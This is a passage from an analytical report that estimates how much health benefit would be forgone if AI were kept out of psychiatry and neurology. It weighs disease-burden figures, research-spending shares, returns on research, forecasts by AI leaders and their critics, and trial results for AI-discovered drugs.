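Schizophrenia and stroke caused almost the same amount of disability in 2023, at 17.0 and 16.7 million YLDs. But GBD attributes about 140 million YLLs to stroke and none to schizophrenia, so stroke's total burden is nine times as large. People with schizophrenia do die early, but GBD counts those deaths under other causes.

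In 2016, Daniel Vigo and colleagues tried to correct for this and other features of GBD's accounting. They raised the estimated share of mental illness, including substance use disorders, from 7.1% to 13.0% of DALYs and from 21.2% to 32.4% of YLDs. They argued that GBD understated mental illness in five ways: it drew the line between psychiatry and neurology in the wrong place, counted suicide separately, assigned all chronic pain to the muscles and joints, left out personality disorders, and took too little account of early deaths from other diseases. In 2022, Arias and colleagues estimated a larger share, attributing 418 million DALYs in 2019 to mental disorders. This was about 16% of the world total and more than three times the conventional estimate.

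The three lists already contain much of the burden that Vigo and colleagues reallocated, including suicide, headaches, dementia and some chronic pain, so adding their correction to any list would count the same DALYs twice. Their point about personality disorders still partly holds, because GBD 2023 covers these disorders only in a residual group of 9.5 million DALYs. That group excludes people who also have another mental or substance use disorder.

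The early deaths are harder to deal with. A rough calculation shows how much they could add. Suppose that 14.2% of people have a mental disorder, which is GBD's age-adjusted figure for 2023, and that they die at 2.2 times the rate of others, as in the review that Arias and colleagues used. The fraction of deaths attributable to mental disorders is then:

0.142 × (2.2 − 1) ÷ [1 + 0.142 × (2.2 − 1)] = 14.6%

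That share of the world's 1.81 billion YLLs is 264 million. Adding the 171 million DALYs already counted gives 435 million, or 15.5% of the world total. The result depends almost entirely on whether mental illness causes the higher death rate. Serious physical illness makes people depressed, and poverty raises the risk of both. The ratio of 2.2 may also be too high for mild anxiety, which is far more common than schizophrenia. If mental disorders cause only half of the extra risk, the ratio is 1.6, and the same formula gives 7.9% of deaths and a total share of 11.2%.

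The Mental Disorder Collaborators agree that GBD misses premature deaths and call this a priority for future work. They would count only deaths where there is evidence that the mental disorder was a cause, using the method GBD already applies to smoking and other risk factors. This test is stricter than a difference in death rates and would probably give a smaller number.

The main calculation keeps GBD's classification of these deaths, but the reassigned figures are useful as a high case. Some heart attacks happen because psychosis or depression makes it hard to stop smoking, keep appointments or take tablets, and better psychiatric treatment may be the only way to prevent them. If so, keeping AI out of psychiatry would also lose some years of life that GBD counts under cardiology.

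### Other ways to measure the burden

In its own estimates for 2019, the World Health Organization attributed about 5% of global DALYs to mental disorders, about 3.5% to neurological conditions and about 1.5% to substance use disorders, roughly 10% altogether. The same groups account for 11.5% in the 2023 figures above. The two totals are close, but they are not fully independent, because the organization takes much of its data on disability from GBD.

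The excluded diseases' share of the burden depends more on how a DALY is defined than on who publishes the estimate. Until the 2010 round, GBD gave future years less weight than present ones and valued a year of young adulthood above a year of childhood or old age. Both rules raised mental disorders' share. Discounting shrinks YLLs because most years lost to an early death lie in the future, while disability in the current year keeps its full value. If discounting cut the world's YLLs by a third, mental disorders would rise from 6.1% of the burden to 7.8% with no change in anyone's health. Stovner and colleagues report that a study based on GBD data for 2000 put brain disorders at 37% of the burden in Western Europe, while their own figure for Norway in 2023 is 27%. The change in definition may help explain the difference.

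**Valuing the burden in money** also raises the share somewhat. Arias and colleagues valued the burden they assigned to mental disorders at about $5 trillion in 2019, with losses ranging from 4% of economic output in eastern sub-Saharan Africa to 8% in high-income North America. Such methods usually value a year of health more where incomes are higher. High-income countries had 28.8 million of the world's 171 million DALYs from mental disorders in 2023. If these were 9% of all DALYs in those countries, about the same as in Norway, and each DALY there counted five times as much as one elsewhere, mental disorders would make up 7.0% of the world's burden by value, compared with 6.1% when every DALY counts equally.

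A measure based on lost earnings would probably increase the share further. The burden rate of mental disorders peaks between the ages of 15 and 19 and stays high until 40, whereas many deaths from stroke and heart disease happen after retirement. But lost earnings should be used with caution as a measure of health, because they leave out the pain of retired people, which also matters.

Using life satisfaction to measure harm could change the result most. GBD's disability weights reflect the judgement of people who have mostly never had the illnesses they compare. Researchers can instead ask people with and without an illness how satisfied they are with their lives, often on a scale from 0 to 10, and treat the difference as the harm. This should give mental disorders more weight, because people get used to some physical limitations, while depression directly affects how someone judges their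 own life.

The method also needs a value for death, which depends on the neutral point, the point on the scale where life is no better than not being alive. Suppose a population has an average satisfaction of 5.5, and depression lowers a person's score by 1.5 points. If the neutral point is 2, a year lost to death means losing 3.5 points, and a year of depression is 43% as bad. If the neutral point is 0, a year of depression is 27% as bad. GBD's average for major depression is about 20%. No survey can settle where the neutral point lies, and people disagree about it for both ethical and factual reasons.

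Doubling the burden of mental disorders is a reasonable test of how a different measure of health might change the results. Mental disorders' share of the global burden would rise from 6.1% to 11.5%, which is less than double because the extra DALYs also enlarge the world total. The narrow list's share would rise from 8.6% to 13.9%, and the middle list's from 12.7% to 17.7%. The choice of measure could therefore matter as much as whether the list includes neurology.

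### Rich and poor countries

GBD finds that the burden of mental disorders per person differs little between richer and poorer countries. It groups countries by a Socio-demographic Index, which combines income, schooling and birth rates. Mental disorders cause 2,184 age-adjusted DALYs per 100,000 people in the highest group and 2,142 in the lowest. The rate varies more between individual countries, from 1,302 in Viet Nam to 3,556 in the Netherlands.

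Mental disorders' *share* of a country's disease burden does depend on its wealth, because poor countries lose many more years of life to infections, childbirth and newborn conditions. If two countries have the same rate of mental disorders but one has twice the overall disease burden per person, mental disorders will make up half as large a share of its burden. Mental disorders account for 9.5% of the world's noncommunicable disease burden, which roughly indicates their share in a country where nearly all of the burden is noncommunicable.

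Norway is such a country. Stovner and colleagues calculated the percentages in this table from GBD 2023. These percentages can be added up in the same way as the world figures.

| Component | Norway | World |
|---|---|---|
| Mental disorders | 9.1% | 6.1% |
| Self-harm | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Alcohol and drug use disorders | 2.6% | about 1.3% |
| **Narrow list** | **13.4%** | **8.6%** |
| Neurological disorders | 9.0% | about 4.1% |
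| **Middle list** | **22.4%** | **12.7%** |
| Stroke | 3.4% | 5.6% |
| **Middle list with stroke** | **25.8%** | **18.3%** |

The middle list's share is nearly twice as large in Norway as it is worldwide. Neurological disorders account for more than half of the difference, mainly because Norway has an old population and dementia alone causes 3.8% of its disease burden. Stroke is the only component with a smaller share in Norway, so whether to exclude it matters less in a rich country.

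The right burden share therefore depends on whose health AI would improve. If new treatments reach rich countries first, as they usually do, the excluded diseases will account for a larger share of the early benefit than of the global burden. A government deciding whether to adopt the restriction should use figures for its own population.

Some of the similarity between rich and poor countries in GBD's mental disorder rates comes from its method. GBD had no data on mental disorders from 75 countries and territories, most of them low- or middle-income, and its model fills such gaps with regional and global patterns. It also assumes the same proportions of mild and severe cases everywhere. If untreated depression is more severe than treated depression, GBD underestimates the burden in countries with few psychiatrists.

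### What the share might be when AI's benefits arrive

The 2023 burden share measures diseases people already have, but the benefits of advanced AI would come over the following decades. Mental disorders made up 3.0% of the world's DALYs in 1990. If their share doubled again, an estimate based on the 2023 figure would be far too low.

DALYs from mental disorders grew by a factor of 2.05 between 1990 and 2023, from 83.6 million to 171 million. The age-adjusted rate per person grew by a factor of 1.29, and population growth and ageing account for the remaining factor of 1.59. If the age-adjusted rate had stayed at its 1990 level, the 2023 total would have been about 133 million DALYs, or 4.8% of the world's burden. So more than half of the rise in mental disorders' share happened because the population grew and aged while the world's total burden hardly changed, from 2.74 billion DALYs to 2.80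 billion.

The rest depends on whether anxiety and depression have really become more common. GBD's estimates of age-adjusted prevalence were 47% higher in 2023 than in 2019 for anxiety disorders and 24% higher for major depression. If both conditions returned to their 2019 rates, mental disorders would drop to about 5.2% of the burden.

Jorge Aguado, a clinical psychologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, warns that the increase may reflect demographic change, better detection or the pandemic. Better detection in clinics is unlikely to explain the increase in anxiety and depression, because GBD takes its data on them from surveys of the general population and excludes patient samples. But people could have become more willing to admit to symptoms in surveys, which would also raise the measured rates. Most of the surveys also date from before 2020, and the recent ones that show an increase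 come mainly from rich countries. The recent rise is therefore a poor basis for long-term projections.

Three simple projections to 2043, twenty years after the latest data, give a rough range. The first two assume that population growth and ageing will keep adding to the burden of mental disorders as they have since 1990, and that the world's total burden will keep growing at its rate since 2010, reaching about 3.07 billion DALYs.

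| Assumption | Mental disorders' share in 2043 |
|---|---|
| Anxiety and depression return to their 2019 rates | 6.2% |
| All rates stay at their 2023 levels | 7.4% |
| The share keeps growing at its average pace since 1990 | 9.4% |

The middle row is the most sensible default, although it may be slightly high because the world's population is growing more slowly than it did in the 1990s. In 2024, GBD researchers forecast that the burden would keep shifting through 2050 from infections to noncommunicable diseases, and from early death to disability. Both shifts would increase mental disorders' share of the burden even if the disorders became no more common.

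Dementia will probably grow faster. *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Biomarkers for Early Detection and Monitoring* cites projections that the number of people with dementia will rise from about 55 million to 139 million by 2050, and the number with Parkinson's disease from 11.8 million in 2021 to 25.2 million. These are counts of people, so DALYs would rise in proportion only if the average case stayed as severe as it is now. On that assumption, the burden of dementia would double to about 80 million DALYs by 2043. Together with modest growth in the other neurological disorders and the 7.4% projection for mental disorders, that would raise the middle list from 12.7% of the world's burden to about 15%. The narrow list would rise by only about one percentage point, so whether AI may work on dementia would matter more in 2043 than it does now.

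## The excluded fields' share of medical research spending

A second common yardstick is the *spending share*, the fraction of all medical research spending that goes to the excluded diseases. If AI mostly speeds up existing research, its benefits may depend more on which diseases are being studied than on which cause the most illness. In the UK, psychiatry and neurology receive about a fifth of the public and charitable research money that can be matched to a disease. Including clinical research on every other disease roughly doubles that share.

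### US spending by institute and by disease

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. Congress gives each NIH institute a separate budget. Five of the 2024 budgets were about $2.2 billion for mental health, $2.6 billion for neurological disorders and stroke, $4.5 billion for ageing, $1.7 billion for drug abuse and $0.6 billion for alcohol abuse. These total $11.6 billion, about a quarter of NIH's budget of roughly $47 billion.

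Institute budgets can be added together because each dollar goes to only one institute, but they don't match diseases exactly. The ageing institute pays for most Alzheimer's research and for work on muscles, bones and hearts. If its budget is left out, the excluded fields' share drops to about 15%.

NIH also reports spending by subject, using the 332 categories in *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026). Some categories cover single diseases, and others cover kinds of work, such as clinical research and clinical trials. Software searches project descriptions for terms chosen by NIH scientists and can assign one project to several categories. A trial of an antidepressant in people with Alzheimer's disease might appear under depression, Alzheimer's, ageing, clinical research and clinical trials, so adding those categories together would count it five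 times. NIH warns that the amounts do not add up to 100% of its spending.

NIH changed its method for fiscal year 2025 to reduce double counting, so some apparent cuts from earlier years reflect only the new method (NIH, 2026). Where the change affected a category by 2% or more, NIH gives recalculated figures for 2023 and 2024 in parentheses, and these are the ones to compare with 2025.

To compare spending with burden, researchers have to match NIH's categories to GBD's. *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding* merged some categories and dropped broad ones, such as cardiovascular disease, that overlap with narrower ones. Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, matched 46 diseases, which accounted for $23.7 billion of NIH's $39.4 billion in 2019.

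The original groups put schizophrenia and stroke under neurology and self-harm under "other", so this report rearranges them to fit its own lists. With those changes, psychiatry (including addiction and suicide) received $3.4 billion and neurology (excluding stroke) received $2.8 billion. Together that is 16% of NIH's total spending, or 26% of the money for the 46 diseases. The true amounts may be higher, since the 46 diseases do not include anxiety, bipolar disorder, epilepsy or headaches.

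Alzheimer's disease and other dementias account for $2.4 billion of the neurology figure. After inflation, NIH spending on them rose by 352% between 2008 and 2019, while their share of the US disease burden stayed at 1.8%. If that spending had stayed at its 2008 level and NIH's total had been the same, psychiatry and neurology would have received 11% of the total instead of 16%.

*The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) attributes the increase to a deliberate decision by Congress. It also notes that some researchers added references to Alzheimer's to barely related grants to get some of the new money. Part of the increase may also come from NIH later widening its Alzheimer's category to include related dementias.

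### A spending share worked out from UK data

The UK figures are easier to use because their categories add up to the total. The UK Clinical Research Collaboration's *UK Health Research Analysis 2022* (2023) covers £2.79 billion of research awards from 152 public and charitable funders. It codes each award by disease and type of research, and divides the award's money among the codes.

The calculation for the middle list has three steps:

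1. **Add up the excluded diseases.** Mental health, which includes addiction, received £187.4 million. Neurology, which includes dementia and Parkinson's disease, received £247.9 million. The sum is £435.3 million. Stroke has its own category and stays out, as it does in the middle list.
2. **Choose the total to divide by.** Dividing by the full £2.79 billion gives 15.6%. But £698.5 million of that went to research that applies to all diseases or fits no other category. Leaving it out reduces the total to £2.09 billion and raises the share to 20.8%. This treats general research as if it helped each disease in proportion to that disease's own funding.
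3. **Add clinical research on other diseases.** Evaluating treatments in patients took 11.6% of the £2.79 billion, managing disease 5.1% and studying health services 8.1%, or 24.8% altogether. Some of this is already in the 20.8%. If clinical research takes the same fraction of funding in every field, the overlap is 0.208 × 0.248, or 5.2 percentage points. The combined share is then 20.8 + 24.8 − 5.2 = 40.4%.

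Adding stroke in the second step would raise 20.8% to 22.1%. The third step is less certain. The overlap is probably larger than 5.2 points, because much of the recent growth in UK mental health research has gone to testing treatments and studying services. If clinical research made up 40% of psychiatric and neurological funding, the combined share would be 37%. Detection and diagnosis receives a further 11.6% of the money, which funds both laboratory work on biological markers and patient screening. Counting all of it as clinical would raise the combined share to about 50%. The Collaboration publishes the data behind its analysis, so a count of the awards could replace these assumptions.

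The ban on clinical work would affect a health ministry's research much more than a typical charity's. The UK's health departments spend 64.5% of their direct research money on the three clinical activities in step 3. Charities spend 58% of theirs on normal biology and the causes of disease, and UK Research and Innovation, the main government research funder, spends 53% on the same two areas.

Psychiatry and neurology's combined share stayed at about 16% of the full total between 2004 and 2022. Mental health rose from 4.3% to 6.7%, while neurology fell from 11.6% to 8.9%.

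### Industry and worldwide spending

Industry paid for about half of UK health research in 2022, £5.01 billion of an estimated £10.13 billion. The UK Clinical Research Collaboration could not divide the industry spending by disease because companies do not publish the necessary data.

The usual substitute is to count the drugs that companies have in development. Cancer has the largest share, and psychiatry and neurology together probably have about 10% to 15%. These counts measure spending poorly, because one late-stage trial can cost more than dozens of laboratory projects. They also leave out psychotherapy and other treatments that no drug company sells. Still, they suggest that industry gives these fields less weight than public funders do. If 10% of industry's spending went to the middle list, the UK share would fall from 21% to about 15%.

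Worldwide figures for mental health research spending are rougher. *Global Mental Health* cites an estimate that funders spend about $3.7 billion a year on mental health research grants, mostly in high-income countries. According to *From Mental Health Industry to Humane Care*, a RAND report traced funding through the acknowledgements in published papers and found that the United States had a 56% share.

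The $3.7 billion is probably too low for the narrow list. NIH alone spent $3.4 billion in 2019 on the psychiatric conditions that Ballreich and colleagues covered, including $2.2 billion for drug and alcohol use disorders. All other funders worldwide can hardly have spent only $0.3 billion, so the global estimate must use a narrower definition of mental health research or leave out some of the money. Dividing the $3.7 billion by a total for all medical research would therefore understate the share.

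### How well spending matches burden

The table compares shares of spending with shares of burden in the same country. The UK burden figures are World Health Organization estimates for 2019. The US percentages are shares of the 46 matched diseases, with the groups rearranged as above.

| Field | Share of research spending | Share of DALYs | Spending ÷ burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: mental health | 8.9% | 12.3% | 0.7 |
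| UK: neurology without stroke | 11.8% | 10.0% | 1.2 |
| UK: cancer | 22.4% | 17.6% | 1.3 |
| US: psychiatry, addiction and self-harm | 14.5% | 17.8% | 0.8 |
| US: neurology without stroke | 12.0% | 3.9% | 3.1 |
| US: cancer | 10.8% | 14.6% | 0.7 |

Psychiatry gets less than its share in both countries, and neurology gets more. The US figure for neurology is very high mostly because of Alzheimer's and because the 46 diseases don't include headaches. The US figure for cancer is low partly because it counts research on 11 named cancers but not research on cancer in general.

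The UK shares here differ from those in the Collaboration's own comparison, which includes general research in total spending. In that comparison, specific diseases account for only about 75% of spending but 100% of DALYs, so most diseases look underfunded. With general research removed from the total, cancer and neurology have larger shares of spending than of DALYs.

Australia resembles the UK. *Fair funding for mental health research* (Yung, Milicevic and Berk, 2023) reports that mental health received 9.3% of the money from the country's main medical research council between 2016 and 2021. Mental and substance use disorders accounted for 12.7% of the disease burden, so the funding share was almost three-quarters of the burden share. The paper describes Australian funding as less than half of what the burden would justify, but that is true only of these disorders' 23.7% share of non-fatal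 burden.

Across all diseases, burden only weakly predicts NIH funding. DALYs explained 39% of the variation in funding between diseases in 1996. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) repeated the analysis with 2006 funding for 29 conditions and found 33%, according to *Comparing Pediatric Dermatology Research Funded by the US National Institutes of Health*. Ballreich and colleagues found 29% for 2019. In their data, a disease with twice the burden of another received about 46% more money on average.

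Carter and Gevorkian found a much weaker relationship for 2019, with DALYs explaining only about 5% of the variation. They used 26 diseases and compared percentages directly, so a few extreme cases had a large effect. Ballreich and colleagues used logarithms, which reduce that effect. Both studies found a poor match, and their different methods probably explain much of the difference between their results.

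Past funding predicts present funding far better than disease burden does. Diseases' NIH funding in 2008 explained 88% of the variation in their 2019 funding. After Ballreich and colleagues accounted for earlier funding, burden was not a statistically significant predictor. They suggest that established researchers and institutions help keep money in the same fields, and they doubt that the best scientific opportunities would stay in the same diseases for so long.

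The spending share is a good measure of where researchers are working but only a fair measure of where funders expect results. Funders consider scientific promise, and the large sums for Alzheimer's partly reflect hope of a treatment. But funders also respond to patient groups, politicians and their own past decisions. A field can keep its funding after its main problems become easier to treat, which Carter and Gevorkian suggest has happened with breast cancer.

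### What research money has returned

Even a perfect record of spending would not show how much health each dollar buys. Research on heart disease could receive twice as much money as research on depression and produce four times the health gain, or only half as much. Estimating the gain from research requires tracing its effects on treatments and patients.

*Medical Research: What's it Worth?* (2008), by a team from Brunel University, RAND Europe and the Office of Health Economics, tried to do this for UK cardiovascular and mental health research. The team started with public and charitable research spending between 1975 and 1992, then estimated how many patients later received improved treatments and how much health each gained, measured in quality-adjusted life years (one year of full health counts as 1). They put a money value on those gains, subtracted the cost of providing the treatments,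 and credited UK research with part of the remainder. They allowed for a delay of about 17 years between research and benefit.

| Annual return on £1 of research | Cardiovascular | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Health gains, after treatment costs | 9p | 7p |
| Wider gains to the economy | 30p | 30p |
| Total | 39p | 37p |

The two fields' totals are almost identical, mainly because the team applied the same estimate of wider economic gains to both. Only the first row is useful for comparing health benefits. In that row, mental health research returned about four-fifths as much as cardiovascular research, a small difference given how many assumptions go into each number. Different choices about which treatments to count, or how much of their success to credit to British scientists, could put mental health ahead.

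Other evidence on returns is less useful for comparing fields. *National Institute for Health Research (NIHR) Health Technology Assessment (HTA) Programme research* cites an analysis of 50 years of NIH funding in which more money for heart disease and stroke was associated with a lower burden, but there was no clear association for cancer or diabetes. Death rates from heart disease also fell because people smoked less, so the correlation cannot show how much of the improvement came from research. NHS R&D Forum's *NIHR Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) gives a return of over £13 for every £1 that the UK health department invests through NIHR, its research funding body, but this is a single figure for all fields and comes from the funder itself.

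These are all average returns on past research. The share of health benefit lost depends on what additional research would achieve with AI, which could be very different. Psychiatry's return might be low because its problems are hard, in which case they may be hard for AI too, or because it has lacked tools that AI could supply.

Research in one field also produces benefits in others. Carter and Gevorkian point out that HIV research helped produce treatments for hepatitis C. Crediting HIV spending only with improvements in HIV would miss that gain, and an estimate based on a field's share of spending would miss such gains too.

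### Why the two shares should not be added or averaged

The middle list accounts for 12.7% of the world's DALYs and 20.8% of the UK's disease-specific research money. These percentages can't be meaningfully added, because the first is a share of years of healthy life lost and the second is a share of spending on the same diseases.

Averaging the fields' shares of research money and disease burden gives about 17%, but this mixes differences between places with differences between measures. These diseases account for a larger share of the burden in rich countries than in the world as a whole. In the UK, mental health and neurology make up 22.3% of DALYs, slightly more than their share of research money. Much of the gap between the two measures therefore disappears when both refer to the same place. The UK totals match closely because mental health gets less research money than its share of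 the burden, while neurology gets more, and the two differences offset each other.

Averaging the burden share and the spending share is defensible only if both estimate the same quantity. As an estimate of the forgone share, the burden share assumes that AI would avert the same fraction of every disease. The spending share assumes that AI would multiply the results of existing research equally in every field, and that each pound spent on research produces the same amount of health. Someone who found these two accounts of AI equally plausible could weight the shares equally, but should state that the weights are a judgement about how AI works.

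Spending can also be adjusted for returns. Suppose that research on the excluded diseases produces seven-ninths as much health per pound as research on other diseases, which extends the mental health and cardiovascular results to every field. The spending share of 20.8% then becomes:

(0.208 × 7/9) ÷ (0.208 × 7/9 + 0.792) = 17.0%

This figure happens to be close to the simple average, but there is a reason for it, and anyone who disputes the seven-ninths can change it.

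In the formula for the forgone share, spending is best used as evidence about the avertable fraction. The formula already includes burden, so multiplying by a spending share would give extra weight to diseases that receive more money partly because they cause more illness. Spending per DALY avoids that problem but is still weak evidence. NIH spent about $1,200 for each US DALY from Alzheimer's and other dementias in 2019 and about $220 for each DALY from depression, but this does not mean that AI could avert five times as large a fraction of the burden from dementia as from depression.

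## How much disease AI could avert in each field

A disease can cause a great deal of ill health and still leave AI little to discover. For example, lead exposure accounts for much of the burden of intellectual disability, and the remedy is to remove the lead, not to develop a new drug, though AI might help a city find its old pipes. Other diseases cause far less illness but could nearly disappear if someone found the right molecule. The avertable fraction accounts for this difference by estimating the share of each disease's burden that AI could avert over twenty years.

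AI would probably avert a slightly smaller fraction of psychiatric and neurological disease than of other disease, but the evidence is indirect and weak enough that the reverse could easily be true.

### What AI leaders promise

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the most detailed predictions in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields and runs as millions of copies. He expects it to deliver in 5 to 10 years the progress in biology that would otherwise take 50 to 100.

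Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, such as mRNA vaccines or the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. The discoveries also tend to come late. Biologists had known about the CRISPR system in bacteria for some 25 years before anyone thought of using it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that someone clever enough to see such connections could make many more of these discoveries, and that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as fast.

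From this he predicts that cancer cases and deaths could fall by 95% or more and that medicine will learn to prevent Alzheimer's disease. He applies the same speed-up to brain research and thinks that "most mental illness can probably be cured", including depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress. He expects it to be harder to treat conditions that reflect the brain's structure, such as some intellectual disabilities, and to reverse existing Alzheimer's damage.

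Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is about as hopeful. Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, quotes him as saying the end of disease is within reach, perhaps "within the next decade or so".

If these predictions came true, the avertable fraction would be close to 1 in every field, and differences between fields would hardly affect the forgone share. But Amodei's case is weaker for mental illness than for cancer. For cancer he cites a measured fall in death rates of about 2% a year, which would remove 87% of cancer deaths over a century. He cites no such trend for mental illness, and he says he is not an expert in psychiatric disease. He guesses that human researchers would cure or prevent most mental illness within 100 years without AI, and that AI would bring those cures forward. If human researchers would achieve little in psychiatry by 2125, using AI to compress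 that century of work into a decade would achieve little too.

### What sceptics answer

In August 2026, Amodei wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. Transformer, which covers AI, quoted the remark in an article arguing that a shortage of data and the slow pace of biology will hold back even a superhuman AI.

The article's example is AlphaFold, which could learn to predict protein shapes because biologists had spent decades filling a public database with measured shapes in a standard format, and because they could check its predictions. Cancer researchers have nothing comparable. Cancer includes more than 200 diseases, and measuring the contents of a tumour cell kills it, so nobody can watch the same cell evolve. Some of the missing data will take years to collect, however capable the AI is, because researchers have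 to wait for mice and people to age.

Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute who wrote *AI vs Cancer* (2026), goes further, arguing in an interview with the Center for Humane Technology that medicine does not lack intelligence. She said that it already has more scientists than it can supply with laboratories, and that medical knowledge has grown hugely since the 1950s without a matching growth in approved treatments. She also pointed out that nobody has cured a complex chronic disease. Medicine has done best against infections, where the drug attacks a microbe and not the patient, and is now making progress with diseases caused by a single faulty gene.

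An AI system can avert DALYs without curing anything, though the warning about the word "cure" is fair. According to Amodei, deaths from heart disease have fallen by more than half through treatments and habits that do not cure the underlying disease. The flat approval record is also ambiguous. It could mean that extra intelligence doesn't help, or that the remaining problems are harder and progress would have stopped without it.

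Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute, finds the leaders' claims vague but also expects a lot from AI. He starts with uses that randomised trials already support. In a trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found about 30% more breast cancers than those who did not. Across 40 trials of colonoscopy, AI raised detection of polyps and other growths by more than 20%. Topol thinks the next big gains will come from preventing cancer, cardiovascular disease and neurodegenerative disease, which develop for about two decades before symptoms appear.

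The forgone share depends on which fields the obstacles affect most. AI has done best in fields such as radiology, where researchers have many standardised measurements and can check answers quickly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, radiology accounts for 1,039 of the 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025, compared with 130 for cardiovascular medicine and 61 for neurology. Neurology gets more help than its 61 devices suggest, because some of the radiology devices analyse brain scans. AI has helped less in psychiatry, because no scan or blood test can diagnose depression.

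These counts reflect where developers found usable data and don't measure how much patients gained. Stanford HAI reports that only 2.4% of the devices with any clinical study had support from a randomised trial.

### Where AI-derived drugs stand

According to Transformer, no drug that its makers describe as AI-discovered had reached the market by August 2026, but several had reached trials in patients, and early results look encouraging. IQVIA (2026), a company that tracks the drug industry, found that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small and young drug companies succeeded in Phase I in the latest three-year period. Phase I, the first stage of human testing, mainly checks safety. Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it in many more patients.

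The 75% is less impressive next to older figures. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) reports that more than 75% of drugs across the whole industry passed Phase I in 2006–2008. The rate later dropped below 40%, partly because companies began testing for early signs of benefit in Phase I and stopping weak drugs sooner. A high pass rate can therefore result from better drugs or from an easier test.

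Even if the drugs are better, a higher success rate in Phase I alone would still leave most of them unapproved. Across all fields from 2014 to 2023, 47.3% of drugs passed Phase I, 28.0% of those passed Phase II, 55.0% of those passed Phase III and 91.8% of those won approval, for an overall success rate of 6.7%. Raising only the Phase I rate, to 75%, would lift the overall rate to 10.6%. Most of the remaining failures would happen in Phase II, when companies often learn that they chose the wrong biological mechanism.

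Stanford HAI describes a protein-design contest that shows a similar gap at an earlier stage. Entrants used AI to design proteins that would bind to a protein of the Nipah virus. The organisers tested more than a thousand designs and confirmed that 99 bound to their target, but none neutralised it.

The table lists six of the better-known drugs that AI helped to find or design.

| Drug | Condition | What AI contributed | Result |
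|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | Lung fibrosis | Choice of target and design of molecule | Better lung function in a small Phase II trial |
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Help with design, alongside physics simulations | Success in Phase III |
| BEN-2293 | Eczema | Choice of target | No benefit in Phase II |
| Ulotaront | Schizophrenia | Screening by effects on mouse behaviour | Success in Phase II, then two failures in Phase III |
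| DSP-1181 | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Design of molecule | Dropped after Phase I |
| VRG50635 | Motor neuron disease | Choice of target | Dropped after an early trial in patients |

The three drugs for psychiatric and neurological conditions all failed, while two of the other three succeeded. This is only weak evidence that AI does worse with brain conditions, because the list is short and favours famous drugs. The details of rentosertib and ulotaront are more informative.

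**Rentosertib** treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually fills the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to identify the protein TNIK as a cause of the scarring and to design a molecule that blocks it. The company tested the drug for 12 weeks on 71 patients in China and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than before, while those on placebo lost an average of 20.

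The trial was designed mainly to test safety, and each group had fewer than 20 patients, so the benefit could shrink or vanish in a larger trial. But the result suggests that AI can find a new mechanism as well as a new molecule, which is what sceptics doubt most. The disease suits the method because scarring happens in tissue that researchers can study in the laboratory, and measuring a patient's breathing gives an objective result within weeks.

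To find **ulotaront**, its developers gave many compounds to mice, filmed the animals and used machine learning to identify compounds that changed behaviour as antipsychotic drugs do. They wanted one that did this without blocking dopamine D2 receptors, which is how those drugs usually work and a source of their side effects. In a four-week trial with 245 patients, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020, scores on a standard symptom scale fell by 17.2 points with the drug and 9.7 with placebo.

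The sponsors, Sumitomo Pharma and Otsuka, then announced in 2023 that two Phase III trials with about 900 patients had failed. In one of them, the placebo group improved by 19.3 points, more than patients on the drug had in the earlier trial. With a placebo response that large, the trial could not reliably distinguish a useless drug from a moderately good one. AI had found a new mechanism for a psychiatric drug, but the field measures success by having clinicians interview patients and score their symptoms, and this method could not show whether the drug worked. Better molecules will not fix that problem, but AI might help by finding a biological marker of schizophrenia or a better way to score symptoms, if researchers can collect the data.

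### Approval rates by field

If psychiatry were unusually resistant to research, its drugs should fail more often than other drugs. Chancellor's figures cover 10,954 development programmes from 2014 to 2023, each testing one drug for one condition.

| Field | Share of drugs entering Phase I that win approval |
|---|---|
| Blood diseases | 19.1% |
| Psychiatry | 8.8% |
| Infectious diseases | 8.4% |
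| All fields | 6.7% |
| Cardiovascular | 6.0% |
| Neurology | 5.3% |
| Cancer | 4.7% |
| Respiratory | 4.5% |

Psychiatry's approval rate is above average and neurology's is somewhat below, but other analyses differ. *Increasing psychopharmacology clinical trial success rates with digital measures and biomarkers* ranks psychiatry last of 21 fields in both Phase I and Phase II, and third from last in Phase III. The two rankings probably use data from different years and divide the fields differently. When a field's rank varies this much between analyses, its approval rate is poor evidence of how hard its diseases are to treat.

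Approval rates also depend on how much risk companies take. As Chancellor notes, an industry that pursued only low-risk projects would produce only copies of existing drugs. Its success rate would be very high, but patients would gain very little. Some approved psychiatric drugs closely resemble older ones. The low approval rate for cancer drugs is partly due to competition, because companies abandon drugs that work but would not sell.

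The most encouraging AI result so far is in lung disease, which belongs to the field with the lowest approval rate in the table. It comes from one small trial, so the evidence is weak. But a field's approval rate can be low because researchers chose the wrong targets, and AI may be able to help them choose better ones.

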